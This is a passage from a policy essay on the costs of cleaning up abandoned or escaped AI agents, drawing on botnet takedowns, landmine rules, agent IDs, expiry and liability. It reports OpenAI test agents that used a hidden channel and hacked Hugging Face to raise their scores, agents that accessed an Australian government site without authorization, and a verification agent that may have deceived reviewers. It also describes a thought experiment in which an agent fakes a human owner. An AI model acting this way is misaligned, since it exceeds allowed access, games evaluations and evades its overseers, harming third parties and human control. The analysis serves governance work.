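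Both removals also depended on the malware accepting commands from addresses that the authorities or their partners controlled. Without such a channel, someone would have to find and delete the program on each host separately, as happened with Conficker.

### What OpenAI spent on its own agents

OpenAI, which was easy to identify and had a great deal of money, launched the agents that got out of its tests in 2026. It had also built the models and owned or rented the computers the agents ran on, so it was the developer, launcher and host.

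In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information that would improve their test scores. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 took part in the attack, according to a legal complaint described in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Outside investigators later focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, at least ten days after the alert.

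By early August, OpenAI had reviewed more than 7 billion logs and used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by the specialized chips that run AI models). Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, asked three infrastructure experts what that computing time was worth. They estimated $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and Forlini considered about $7 million a safe figure.

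By the end of September, the review had grown to cover about 50 petabytes of records and occupied roughly 7,000 chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That is about $3 per chip per hour, which is within the experts' range. Thirty days at this rate would cost $15 million, or $150,000 for each of the first 100 organizations that OpenAI notified. AI systems sift the records, and people examine what those systems flag.

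Some of this may not be extra spending. Forlini points out that OpenAI may have taken the chips from its research budget, and an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI still gave up whatever research it would otherwise have run on those chips. It also paused the training of its most capable models in September, and the cost of that delay could well exceed the cost of the review, though there is no public estimate.

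Almost all the known spending went on finding out what the agents had done and to whom. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes evidence from outside researchers that the agents may still have been attacking sites in September, even though removing them should have been easy because OpenAI could switch off its own machines.

Verification was also difficult. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. This was far too much to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. They do not believe that it deceived them but cannot confirm this, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

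### The request for $100 million

Hugging Face has not published what the breach cost it. Its staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), commercial AI tools rejected the company's requests for help because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so it ran an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia still agreed in early September to buy the company for $13 billion. That price is little help in estimating the loss, since nobody knows what it would have been without the breach.

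Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI's executives in July and asked them to release the full record of what the agents did, so that any researcher could study it. He also asked them to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences against such attacks. The $100 million is not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, although news reports called the request a bill. That sum would have paid for 200 days of OpenAI's own review at $500,000 a day.

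Meeting the request might also have cost OpenAI much less than $100 million. Forlini cites a December 2025 report that OpenAI earned a 70% margin on the computing it sold. If Delangue meant computing at retail prices, OpenAI could have supplied it for about $30 million.

*Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. OpenAI has since partly met the first by publishing a technical report and giving the METR and Redwood researchers access to its records. There is no public sign of a payment or a settlement. Hugging Face did not sue, and the only lawsuit over the breach was filed in September by a non-profit group, which is not asking for damages.

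### The smaller victims

Many of the other organizations affected are much less able to absorb the cost. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had sent its servers millions of automated requests and run hundreds of thousands of searches on Wikidata, its public database of facts. The foundation says this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old. Its staff then had to work out who was responsible. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) notes that donors paid for that work but does not say how much.

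A little-used German programming wiki had no such staff. Agents made more than 15,000 edits there, using its pages as a message board, and kept posting after moderators began deleting their posts in June, according to Fortune (2026). Others left messages on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and one page at Vanderbilt University received tens of thousands of visits, Fortune (2026) reports. Unpaid outsiders did much of the tracing. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites within hours of the first report on the German wiki.

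In Australia the public bore part of the cost, because officials had to establish what OpenAI's agents had accessed. In June one agent got past the restrictions on a government website for Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI apologized, named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed, and set up a local taskforce. TechSpot reports that the confirmed unauthorized access was limited to the Medicare site and that the agents saw only public information on the others.

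The same applies to the other organizations on OpenAI's list, which had more than 100 names by 26 September. OpenAI sends a notice even when it cannot tell whether information was meant to be public, so each recipient has to find out whether an agent broke in. If 100 recipients each spent $5,000 of staff time on this, an invented but modest figure, the total would be $500,000, or about what OpenAI's review costs in a day. If each hired outside investigators for $100,000, the total would be $10 million. OpenAI's notices help recipients know where to look, but they also leave them with part of the work.

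The number of notices could rise a good deal. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in September. These include successful and failed attempts, as well as tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most are not known to have harmed anyone outside, but each one still needs checking.

Anthropic reviewed its records after the Hugging Face breach and disclosed three unrelated cases in which its models had reached outside systems. In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counts five such cases in July and August across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. There are no public figures for what Anthropic or the organizations affected by its models spent.

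### Who paid in each case

| Party | Conficker | Emotet | PlugX | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | No known payment for cleanup | No known payment for cleanup | No known payment for cleanup | $4–15 million in computing by early August, over $500,000 a day by late September |
| Developer | No known payment for cleanup | No known payment for cleanup | No known payment for cleanup | OpenAI again |
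| Host | Owners' time and repairs, providers' staff; no figure | Owners' further checks; no figure | Little, as the FBI did the removal | OpenAI again |
| Victim | $50–100 each for close to a million buyers of fake antivirus software | Hundreds of millions of dollars in damage | No figure | Staff time at Hugging Face, Wikimedia and others; no figure |
| Security firms and researchers | Staff time, and a $250,000 reward offered by Microsoft | No figure | $7 for an internet address, plus Sekoia's staff time | Volunteers' and outside researchers' time; no figure |
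| Taxpayer | Police, and part of the national programmes; no figure | Police in eight countries; no figure | French police and the FBI; no figure | Australian officials' time; no figure |

The gaps in the table are a reason for caution. The measured costs are mostly those of large organizations, while thousands of small costs, such as a technician's afternoon or a moderator's weekend, are never recorded. The victims' share is therefore probably larger than the published numbers suggest.

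OpenAI is the only launcher in the table known to have paid for a cleanup, and it did so without a court order. It had the records, chips and engineers to do the work, and strong reasons to do it. Forlini notes that hacking another company is a serious crime when a person does it, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, who would want to know whether they could trust it. Conficker's launchers had none of these motives, and the providers who could have helped had only weak ones.

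Even OpenAI mostly paid for its own part of the cleanup. There is no public record that it reimbursed Wikimedia, the German wiki or the Australian government for theirs. Victims can recover their costs when whoever launched the agent is identifiable and solvent, but they still have to ask, and a wiki moderator is unlikely to hire a lawyer over a few evenings of cleanup.

Some security experts regard the July breach as ordinary carelessness. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called it negligence, and the computer scientist Vishal Misra said the test's security was "extremely lax". If they are right, the 2026 incidents show how a rich company handles its own accident but are a poor guide to what happens when nobody is in charge.

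The larger figures are still projections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a botnet of AI agents could cause billions of dollars in damage. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, described an agent running on outside computers without their owners' knowledge. Those owners would be paying for its electricity and computing before anyone started looking for it. If there were no launcher to pursue, they would also pay for the cleanup, unless a public fund covered the orphan share, the part of the bill that belongs to parties who are missing or cannot pay.

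## Making agents findable and making them expire

Cleaning up an agent costs less, whoever pays, if the agent is easy to find or has already stopped. Governments tried this approach with mines in 1996, when they tightened an older treaty on how armies may use them. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, still lets armies use mines, but it requires them to use anti-personnel mines that deminers can find, to record where they lay mines and, in many cases, to use mines that stop working by themselves.

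Launchers could have the same three duties for agents: to make them detectable, to make them attributable, and to make them stop by default. An agent is detectable if a third party can easily tell it is present, and attributable if someone can trace its launcher. It stops by default if it shuts down unless a person acts to keep it running. A rule can impose one of these duties without the others. An agent that labels all its messages as machine-written may still have no traceable launcher, and one that expires after 30 days may be hard to detect until then.

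### The 1996 rules for mines

Article 4 of the protocol bans anti-personnel mines that are not detectable. Under a technical annex, a mine must give an ordinary detector at least as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron in a single lump. Makers have had to build this into new mines since 1997, while armies could attach metal to older ones before laying them. Article 3(5) also bans mines designed to explode when a detector passes over them, which the 8-gram standard alone would allow.

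The iron in a mine does not show who laid it, but minefield records can be used to identify the army responsible. Under Article 9, armies must record each minefield's position relative to at least two reference points, the number and type of mines, and the date of laying. When the fighting ends, they must use these records to protect civilians and share those for land they no longer control with the other side and the United Nations. Each new mine is also marked with its country of origin, month and year of production, and serial or lot number, so it can be traced to the factory.

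The rules on expiry cover anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and those that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced and guarded areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A back-up mechanism makes up the difference. If 10% of the mines survive, the back-up may fail in at most 1% of those:

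$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

The back-up can be as simple as a battery that the mine needs in order to explode. *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), which the United States wrote to persuade other governments to adopt similar rules for anti-vehicle (AV) mines, compares self-destruction to an alarm clock and the battery to a flashlight. Like a broken alarm clock, a broken self-destruct mechanism never goes off, so the mine stays dangerous, but a mine with a dead battery can't explode, just as a broken flashlight can't light up.

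The protocol is vaguer about who clears the mines that remain. Article 3(2) makes each side responsible for the mines it used, but Article 10 requires whoever controls the land when the fighting ends to clear them. An army that has lost the land must provide only "technical and material assistance", and the protocol sets no amount. If the same rule applied to agents, hosts would have to remove them with some help from launchers.

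### How well those rules have worked

Expiry works when makers build it in. The United States tested 66,258 self-destructing mines, and none was live after 15 days. If the tests were representative, the true failure rate is probably below one in 20,000. American forces used 165,030 such mines in the Gulf War, and clearance teams later found about 1% of them, which had broken or never activated. The United States had an interest in showing that the mines worked, but even a much worse record would have met the protocol's limits.

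The metal costs about 8 cents a mine, and the two expiry mechanisms together cost less than $20. The metal adds little to the price of a $3 mine, but the mechanisms could raise it to nearly $23. That is still cheap compared with clearing a mine. But the army that lays the mine would pay for the mechanisms, and somebody else would save the clearance cost, so few armies would add them unless a rule required it.

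Expiry reduces the danger from mines more than it reduces the work of searching for them, because somebody still has to confirm that the ground is safe, and a mine with a dead battery still contains explosive. The US paper therefore counts "mine-years", the number of mines multiplied by how long they stay live, and estimates that the expiry rules cut the risk by 99.6%. A mine that meets the standard stays live for at most 39 days on average, apart from a one in 1,000 chance of lasting much longer. If an ordinary mine lasts 30 years, a rough calculation gives a similar reduction of about 99.5%.

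The protocol is much weaker on anti-vehicle mines, which need not be detectable. Those that soldiers lay by hand need not expire, and scattered ones must expire only "to the extent feasible". UNODA, UNMAS and GICHD's *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines*, an account of a 2015 meeting hosted by two UN agencies and the Geneva demining centre, describes the results: anti-vehicle mines caused more than 57% of Cambodia's landmine casualties between 2010 and 2014, and many of those in Afghanistan contain very little metal.

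Record-keeping has also worked badly. In South Sudan, deminers had found more than thirty types of anti-vehicle mine and had no records of how many there were or where. Armed groups are less likely than armies to keep records, and speakers at the meeting said it was even harder to establish who had laid a particular mine. A duty built into the product is probably easier to enforce than a duty to keep records, because one decision at a factory covers every mine it makes, while good records depend on thousands of soldiers doing paperwork during a war.

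Many governments thought that rules of this kind did not go far enough. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, explains that the 1996 negotiators could not reach consensus on a total ban. Supporters of a ban then negotiated a separate treaty, the 1997 Ottawa Convention (the Mine Ban Treaty mentioned earlier), which prohibits anti-personnel mines whether or not they expire. A ban is easier to check because nobody has to test how long a battery lasts, but it requires governments to give up the weapon altogether.

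Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, all because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. Ukraine could not withdraw in the middle of a war, so it announced a suspension instead. The five that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so any anti-personnel mines they lay must be detectable, and must either expire or stay inside a guarded area. This is a reason to back up a ban with more modest rules, though it's too early to know whether those rules will hold under the same pressure.

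### Marking agents

An agent identifier, a label on an agent's messages and requests, is the closest equivalent to the 8 grams of iron. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a request to another company's service could carry the label in a header, a short line of information sent before the request itself. A label may identify a particular agent or only show that some agent is involved. The second kind is enough for detection.

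A mark that hosts could look for automatically would make cleanup much cheaper in the invented example, where 40 copies of an agent are hidden among 100,000 servers. Suppose checking for the mark costs nothing and rules out 99% of the servers. Inspectors then search the remaining 1,000 servers at $5 each, remove the 40 copies and recheck 100 servers. The total bill falls from $570,000 to $25,500.

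| Who carries a mark | Search | False alarms | Removal | Recheck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $500,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $570,000 |
| All 40 copies | $5,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $500 | $25,500 |
| 39 of the 40 copies | $500,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $570,000 |
| Nobody, and 1,000 lawful agents cause false alarms | $500,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $1,070,000 |
| 900 of those 1,000 lawful agents | $500,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $620,000 |

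If even one copy lacks the mark, the inspectors would also have to search the 99,000 servers they had ruled out, and the whole saving would disappear. Marks can therefore make a partial cleanup very cheap, but a complete cleanup is cheap only if every copy is marked.

Marks on lawful agents are useful even if the agent inspectors are looking for has none. In the last two rows of the table, 1,000 lawful agents look suspicious and each costs $500 to examine. If 900 of them carry a valid mark, inspectors can skip those and save $450,000. This benefit is more realistic because it depends on people who have no reason to hide.

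Rules for agents would also need an equivalent of Article 3(5) that bans building an agent to hide from inspectors or to do damage when inspectors look for it.

### Tracing the launcher

A label that names only the model leads investigators to the developer, who may have millions of customers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance its own ID, much as every Boeing 747 has its own tail number. The ID could include the name of the company running the agent, the agent's past incidents and links to any agents it created. If each of the 40 copies had an ID that pointed back to the original, finding one would help investigators trace the rest.

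Someone has to keep the list of IDs, and the largest existing attempt, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, is not encouraging. It is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain. Each registration creates a digital token, and whoever holds the token counts as the agent's owner. The standard does not require registrants to prove who they are, and registrations have no end date, so an entry stays unchanged even if the owner dies.

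In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had a valid registration file that listed a service through which others could reach them. The share ranged from 3% to 15% depending on the blockchain. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents, and over half of the entries did not link to a file.

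The registry's reviews were no more reliable. Posting one cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents, and Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probable fakes, in which one person or group poses as many reviewers. A registry that anyone can join for almost nothing gives investigators little useful information.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a stricter version, modelled on company registers. An agent would act through a legal entity with a recorded owner and sign its requests with a secret digital key. A bank or shop could check the signature against the public register in milliseconds. This would make ownership traceable, provided the registrar verifies the owner.

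Hosts' records are the other way to find an agent's launcher. Chan, Ezell and colleagues recommend that the companies running agents, and the services those agents use, keep activity logs, which could include how long an agent has been running and how much computing it has used. The logs may have to be kept after the agent stops, since harm can come to light later. They could also show that a launcher has shut an agent down and is entitled to a deposit back.

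Companies currently have reasons to delete logs quickly, because storage costs money and business customers ask for confidentiality. In early 2024, one Google service that promised not to log customers' use of its models still held the data for 72 hours. But Australian officials learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got past the restrictions on the Medicare site in June. By then, a host that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs from the incident to examine.

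Longer records reduce privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), the digital identity specialist Heather Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a flight. The instructions might mention a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller's employer must not hear about. The website selling the ticket would need none of this, but an ID that follows the agent from site to site could let someone piece it together. A few companies also dominate cloud computing, so making them monitor agents would let them observe much of society.

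The 1996 rules suggest a way to limit the damage. Eight grams of iron reveals only that a mine is there. Similarly, an agent's public mark could show only that it is an agent with current permission to run, while a registrar keeps the launcher's name and releases it for an investigation. Chan, Kolt and colleagues describe this kind of selective disclosure, but warn that it is difficult to stop anyone who receives a name from passing it on.

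### Permission that runs out

Many forgotten agents already shut down by accident when a credit card expires, but agents that fund themselves keep running. Expiry by default would stop those too, because an agent would need a person's permission to keep running even if it had its own money. A host might grant permission for 90 days and suspend the account unless somebody renews it.

As with mines, the details matter. A kill switch is like the alarm clock, because somebody has to notice the agent, reach it and send a command that works. Permission that lapses is more like the battery, because it runs out without anyone revoking it. *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) describes a registry that works this way. An authorized issuer registers each agent with an end date, and anyone can check the registry to see whether the agent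 is still valid. But an expired agent may keep running unless its host and the services it uses act on its registry status.

If an owner disappears at a random point in a 90-day renewal period, the agent runs for another 45 days on average. That is 96% less time than an agent that stays on a forgotten server for three years. A 30-day period would cut the average to 15 days but triple the number of renewals.

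Renewal need not be expensive. If it takes a person five minutes every 90 days, at $60 an hour, it costs about $20 a year per agent. But a company with 1,000 agents would spend $20,000 a year, and would be tempted to have a script renew them. The agents would then keep running after the last person who understood them had left, which the rule should prevent.

Stopping agents by default can also do harm. Unlike a mine with a dead battery, an agent that schedules a hospital's operating theatres may be more dangerous stopped than running. Such agents would need repeated warnings before they expire and a second person who can renew them. Exempting them from expiry would be a mistake, because an ownerless agent in a hospital is one of the worst kinds to have.

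Copies of an agent are also more likely than mines to fail together. If each of 40 mines independently has a one in 1,000 chance of outliving its deadline, there is about a 4% chance that any will, and if any do, it will probably be only one. Forty copies of an agent share the same code, so a fault in a shut-off built into that code could leave all 40 running. Having the hosts enforce the deadline gives some protection, because different hosts are less likely to make the same mistake.

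Stopping an agent does not remove it. The United States notes that deminers may have to treat even a neutralized mine as hazardous. Similarly, anyone with access to a suspended agent's files might restart it. Hosts could delete the files after a grace period in which the owner can object.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The law requires very little of this. The European Union's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to be registered in a public database. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), this probably leaves out most agents. The database also records only the system and its provider, not where each copy is running. Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, but this doesn't help a host whose servers run an agent that deals only with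 other programs.

American rules are mostly voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends that companies keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity and notify the government and anyone affected. It is mainly for organizations that train or test advanced agents. Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

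The technical standards are also unfinished. Early in the year, NIST began an initiative on agent standards, with identity among its research topics (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked, among other basic questions, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. In October, NIST was still publishing general principles (Booth, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, 2026). Flanagan describes similar discussions at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants were still working out how to distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it.

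Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a general rule that an agent must stop unless a person renews it.

### Whether rules bind only the willing

The obvious objection to all three duties is that the people who cause the most trouble will ignore them. Hu and Fangting concede that their own imaginary standard "binds only the willing". Someone who releases an agent as a provocation has no reason to mark it or give it an end date.

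An agent needs services that other people run, and those people can refuse to deal with it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask large customers for proof that their agents carry identifiers, and that banks could turn away agents without them. Hu and Fangting add that websites could delist a feral agent and that issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to ordinary money) could freeze its funds. They compare this to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate.

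Refusal can work without being universal, because many self-funding agents would have thin profits. The weekly income of $200 and running cost of $168 quoted earlier come from different systems, but they give a sense of scale. An agent with those figures would start losing money if its income fell by more than 16%. Hosts and payment companies could make the business unprofitable without finding every copy.

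Spreading a standard this way also has a precedent in HTTPS, which lets a browser check that it has reached the right website. HTTPS became normal without a central enforcer. Browsers, search engines and other organizations pushed for it, and the non-profit Let's Encrypt supplied the necessary certificates for free. But websites wanted visitors, and visitors gained from the check, whereas a shop that turns away unmarked agents may lose sales to one that doesn't.

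Many services cannot easily refuse traffic that lacks an agent ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that ordinary programs have no IDs, so a service used by both programs and agents may struggle to require them. Wikipedia, for example, could not turn away every visitor without an agent ID, because its human readers don't have one. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend that agents without IDs should still get access, but that financial services could limit how many requests they make. That is sensible while few agents have IDs, but it would slow agents without IDs rather than shut them out.

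The reply fails for hijacked machines. The owner of a hijacked computer doesn't know it is hosting an agent, and so cannot refuse it. The agent pays no rent, and if it doesn't need to buy or sell anything, payment companies can't stop it either. Conficker was still on nearly a million machines after six years, though its launchers were gone and it earned them nothing. Marks would help a little by clearing lawful agents of suspicion, but dealing with agents on hijacked machines would mostly require the methods used against botnets, such as quarantine and removal by court order.

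Marks and end dates are harder to apply to open models that people run on their own computers, because only the user can attach the mark or enforce the end date. Chan, Ezell and colleagues expected in 2024 that companies running models for customers would account for a substantial share of agents, because only they offered the most capable ones. But Hugging Face used an open model on its own systems to investigate its breach, which shows that serious work no longer requires such a company.

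Such an agent still has a host, because somebody owns the computer and pays for the electricity. If that person dies or moves away, the machine will probably shut down before long. The agent becomes much harder to stop if it earns enough to rent servers elsewhere, but then it again needs hosts and payment companies, which can refuse it. The serious gap is an agent that takes payment in a currency nobody can freeze and finds a host that asks no questions. Refusal would make such agents rarer and poorer, but some would survive.

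If important services strictly refuse agents from unapproved companies, people will have to use the approved companies' agents even when those agents log too much or work badly in the user's language. Free certification open to anyone, modeled on Let's Encrypt, would reduce this risk, but a certificate that is easier to get proves less about the person who holds it.

### Forged marks and invented owners

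Once an ID gives agents access to services, people will want to fake one. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks in *IDs for AI Systems*: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing one, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures expose invented IDs. The third attack is harder to deal with because the ID is real, and a thief who has the secret key can sign with it. An end date helps here too, since a stolen ID is useful only until it needs renewing, provided that renewal requires more than the key.

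The hardest case is an otherwise genuine ID whose owner does not exist. Hu and Fangting arrive at this case by playing both sides of a game in which one team designs rules for agents on a blockchain and the other tries to defeat those rules. Their fictional standard, ERC-42424, lets the named heir claim an agent when its human owner dies. If no heir comes forward, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common trust.

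Each safeguard creates a new way to attack the system. The system relies on witnesses to report an owner's death, so attackers could bribe them to declare a living owner dead and take the agents, or suppress the news of a real death and keep the proceeds. The worst risk is that an heir who automatically inherits a valuable agent has a reason to want the owner dead. Waiting periods and extra witnesses reduce these risks, but they bring back the registrars and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

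In the final round, the agent obeys the rules by presenting an owner who has passed every check for being human. But the owner is a fake that the agent controls, so the agent ends up inheriting itself. Hu and Fangting conclude that stricter checks only postpone the problem, because an agent that can pass a test for being human can always supply its own owner.

This is a thought experiment, and it assumes agents far more capable and deceitful than the forgotten inbox assistant. It does not weaken the case for expiry when owners have lost interest or died, since nobody would bother to invent an owner for those agents. But it shows that a name in a register is weak evidence that anyone will answer for an agent. An agent's permission could be renewed in an invented owner's name every 90 days for decades, and a victim who sued would find nobody to pay. Money the registrar already holds would still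 be there, whether or not the owner was real.

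## Liability, and launchers who cannot pay

Making the launcher pay for cleanup is the simplest way to close the cost gap. A launcher who expects to pay has a reason to set an end date, leave the keys where somebody else can find them and shut the agent down when the work is over. Officials don't have to work out in advance which of these precautions is best. But liability doesn't work if the owner is fictitious, and many real owners can't afford to pay.

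### The case for charging the launcher

The argument for launcher liability depends on four premises: the launcher controls the risk of abandonment, investigators can find the launcher, the launcher can afford the bill, and the launcher expects to receive it. An unexpected bill may still be fair, but it doesn't change what the launcher did beforehand. The table gives a rough judgment of the typical case for each way agents lose their owners.

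| How the agent loses its owner | Launcher controls the risk | Investigators can find the launcher | Launcher can pay | Launcher expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody forgets it | Yes | Usually | Usually | No |
| The owner dies or loses the keys | Only beforehand | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The owner goes bankrupt | Only beforehand | Yes | No | Only in part |
| Somebody releases it on purpose | Until the release | Not if anonymous | Often not | No |
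| It escapes from a developer's test | Until the escape | Yes | Yes, if the developer is large | Probably |

Liability makes people careful only if they expect that they might become liable, and this assumption is weak for forgotten agents because nobody sets up an inbox assistant planning to forget it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of an agent worth 100 to its creator, who has a 10% chance of losing it. The agent's expected value is 90, so a creator who considered that chance would not spend 91 to build it, but one who never thought about it would. Fagan concludes that careless losses don't discourage people from building agents. For the same reason, liability for losing an agent does little to make people careful if they never consider that they might lose it.

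When an owner dies, nobody is left to control the agent, and creditors often have only a limited time to claim against the estate. A bankrupt firm is easy to find but cannot pay in full. Someone who releases an agent on purpose has the most control, but heavy liability gives that person a strong reason to stay anonymous. Truth Terminal's creator, for example, wanted an audience but might have been less open about the agent if that meant risking a $570,000 bill.

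Liability works best against a large developer whose agents escape from a test, because such a company has money, records and a reputation to protect. Most of the 2026 incidents were of this kind, so they make liability look more effective than it would be against ownerless agents in general.

### Three meanings of "ex ante liability"

Some proposals would make launchers liable "ex ante", or before the harm. People use the phrase for three quite different things.

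Liability rules can be settled before anything goes wrong. If a statute makes launchers responsible for abandoned agents, they know they are liable and can plan for it. But they still pay only after the harm, so clear rules strengthen the expectation of paying without giving launchers any more money to pay with.

Charging someone for cleanup can also mean holding them liable for a risk that has not yet harmed anyone. Suppose a technician finds an idle agent on a hospital's server. No patient has suffered and no data is missing, but somebody still has to remove the agent and check the other machines. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* considers whether anyone can sue over a danger from AI before disaster strikes, and its headline quotes lawyers as saying "not so fast". Courts usually want to see an injury before they let a suit proceed.

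One exception is *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), in which California's Supreme Court accepted that people exposed to toxic waste could recover the cost of medical tests before they fell ill. The cost of checking a hospital's servers for more copies of an agent is similar, although a court might not accept the comparison.

Finally, it can mean securing the money in advance, through a bond or compulsory insurance. This is the only version that helps if the launcher cannot pay.

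### Liability compared with regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares suing people after they cause harm with regulating them beforehand. Shavell bases the comparison on who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for all of it, whether they are likely to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

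Liability works better than regulation when private parties know more than officials do. A launcher knows what an agent is for and how much damage it might do, and can choose precautions to match. A regulator who writes one rule for every agent will make it too strict for some and too lax for others. But a regulator can see that an agent should have an end date without knowing much about it.

Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where something went wrong, while a regulation applies to everyone. If renewing an agent's permission costs $20 a year, as in the earlier estimate, renewals for a million agents cost $20 million a year. That would pay for 35 cleanups at $570,000 each, so a renewal rule is worth its cost only if it prevents at least that many a year.

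Regulation has the advantage over liability when people cannot pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Someone with $50,000 has little reason to care whether a judgment is for $100,000 or $10 million, and someone nobody can trace need not worry about either. Both problems are common among launchers of ownerless agents, so regulation deserves a larger role here than it does for most software. Shavell concluded that the best policy often combines regulation and liability, since each makes up for some of the other's defects.

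### A launcher with $50,000

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell returned to people who cannot pay the damages a court could award. The threat of damages only partly deters them. He found that they take too little care, engage in too many risky activities and have less reason to buy liability insurance, which would mainly protect money they don't have.

In the invented example from earlier, cleanup costs $570,000. If the launcher has a 10% chance of abandoning the agent, the expected cost is $57,000. A $10,000 expiry safeguard that cuts this chance to 1% would lower the expected cost to $5,700, saving society $51,300, or $41,300 after paying for the safeguard.

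If the launcher has only $50,000, a court can take no more than that. The safeguard costs $10,000 but reduces the launcher's expected loss by only $4,500, from $5,000 to $500, so the launcher does without it.

More generally, the launcher's gain from a safeguard is

$$G = q \times (p_0 - p_1) \times \min(A, C)$$

Here q is the chance that someone traces the launcher and wins in court, p₀ is the chance of abandonment without the safeguard, p₁ is the chance of abandonment with it, A is the launcher's assets, and C is the cost of cleanup. The launcher buys the safeguard if it costs less than G.

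| Launcher's assets | Chance of paying if the agent is abandoned | Gain from the safeguard | Buys it for $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 100% | $4,500 | No |
| $200,000 | 100% | $18,000 | Yes |
| $200,000 | 50% | $9,000 | No |
| $570,000 or more | 100% | $51,300 | Yes |
| $570,000 or more | 15% | $7,695 | No |

If enforcement is certain, the safeguard is worth buying only for a launcher who has about $111,000 or more. Even a launcher who could pay the whole bill will not buy it if the chance of having to pay is less than about one in five. Better tracing can therefore make rich launchers more careful, but it does not change the decision of a launcher with $50,000, who would refuse the safeguard even if a lawsuit were certain.

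The same launcher is also too willing to launch. If the agent is likely to earn $20,000, the launcher compares that with its own expected loss of $5,000 and goes ahead, but society loses $37,000 once the expected cleanup is included. With the safeguard, the launch would have left society $4,300 better off, so the agent is worth launching only if somebody makes the launcher use the safeguard.

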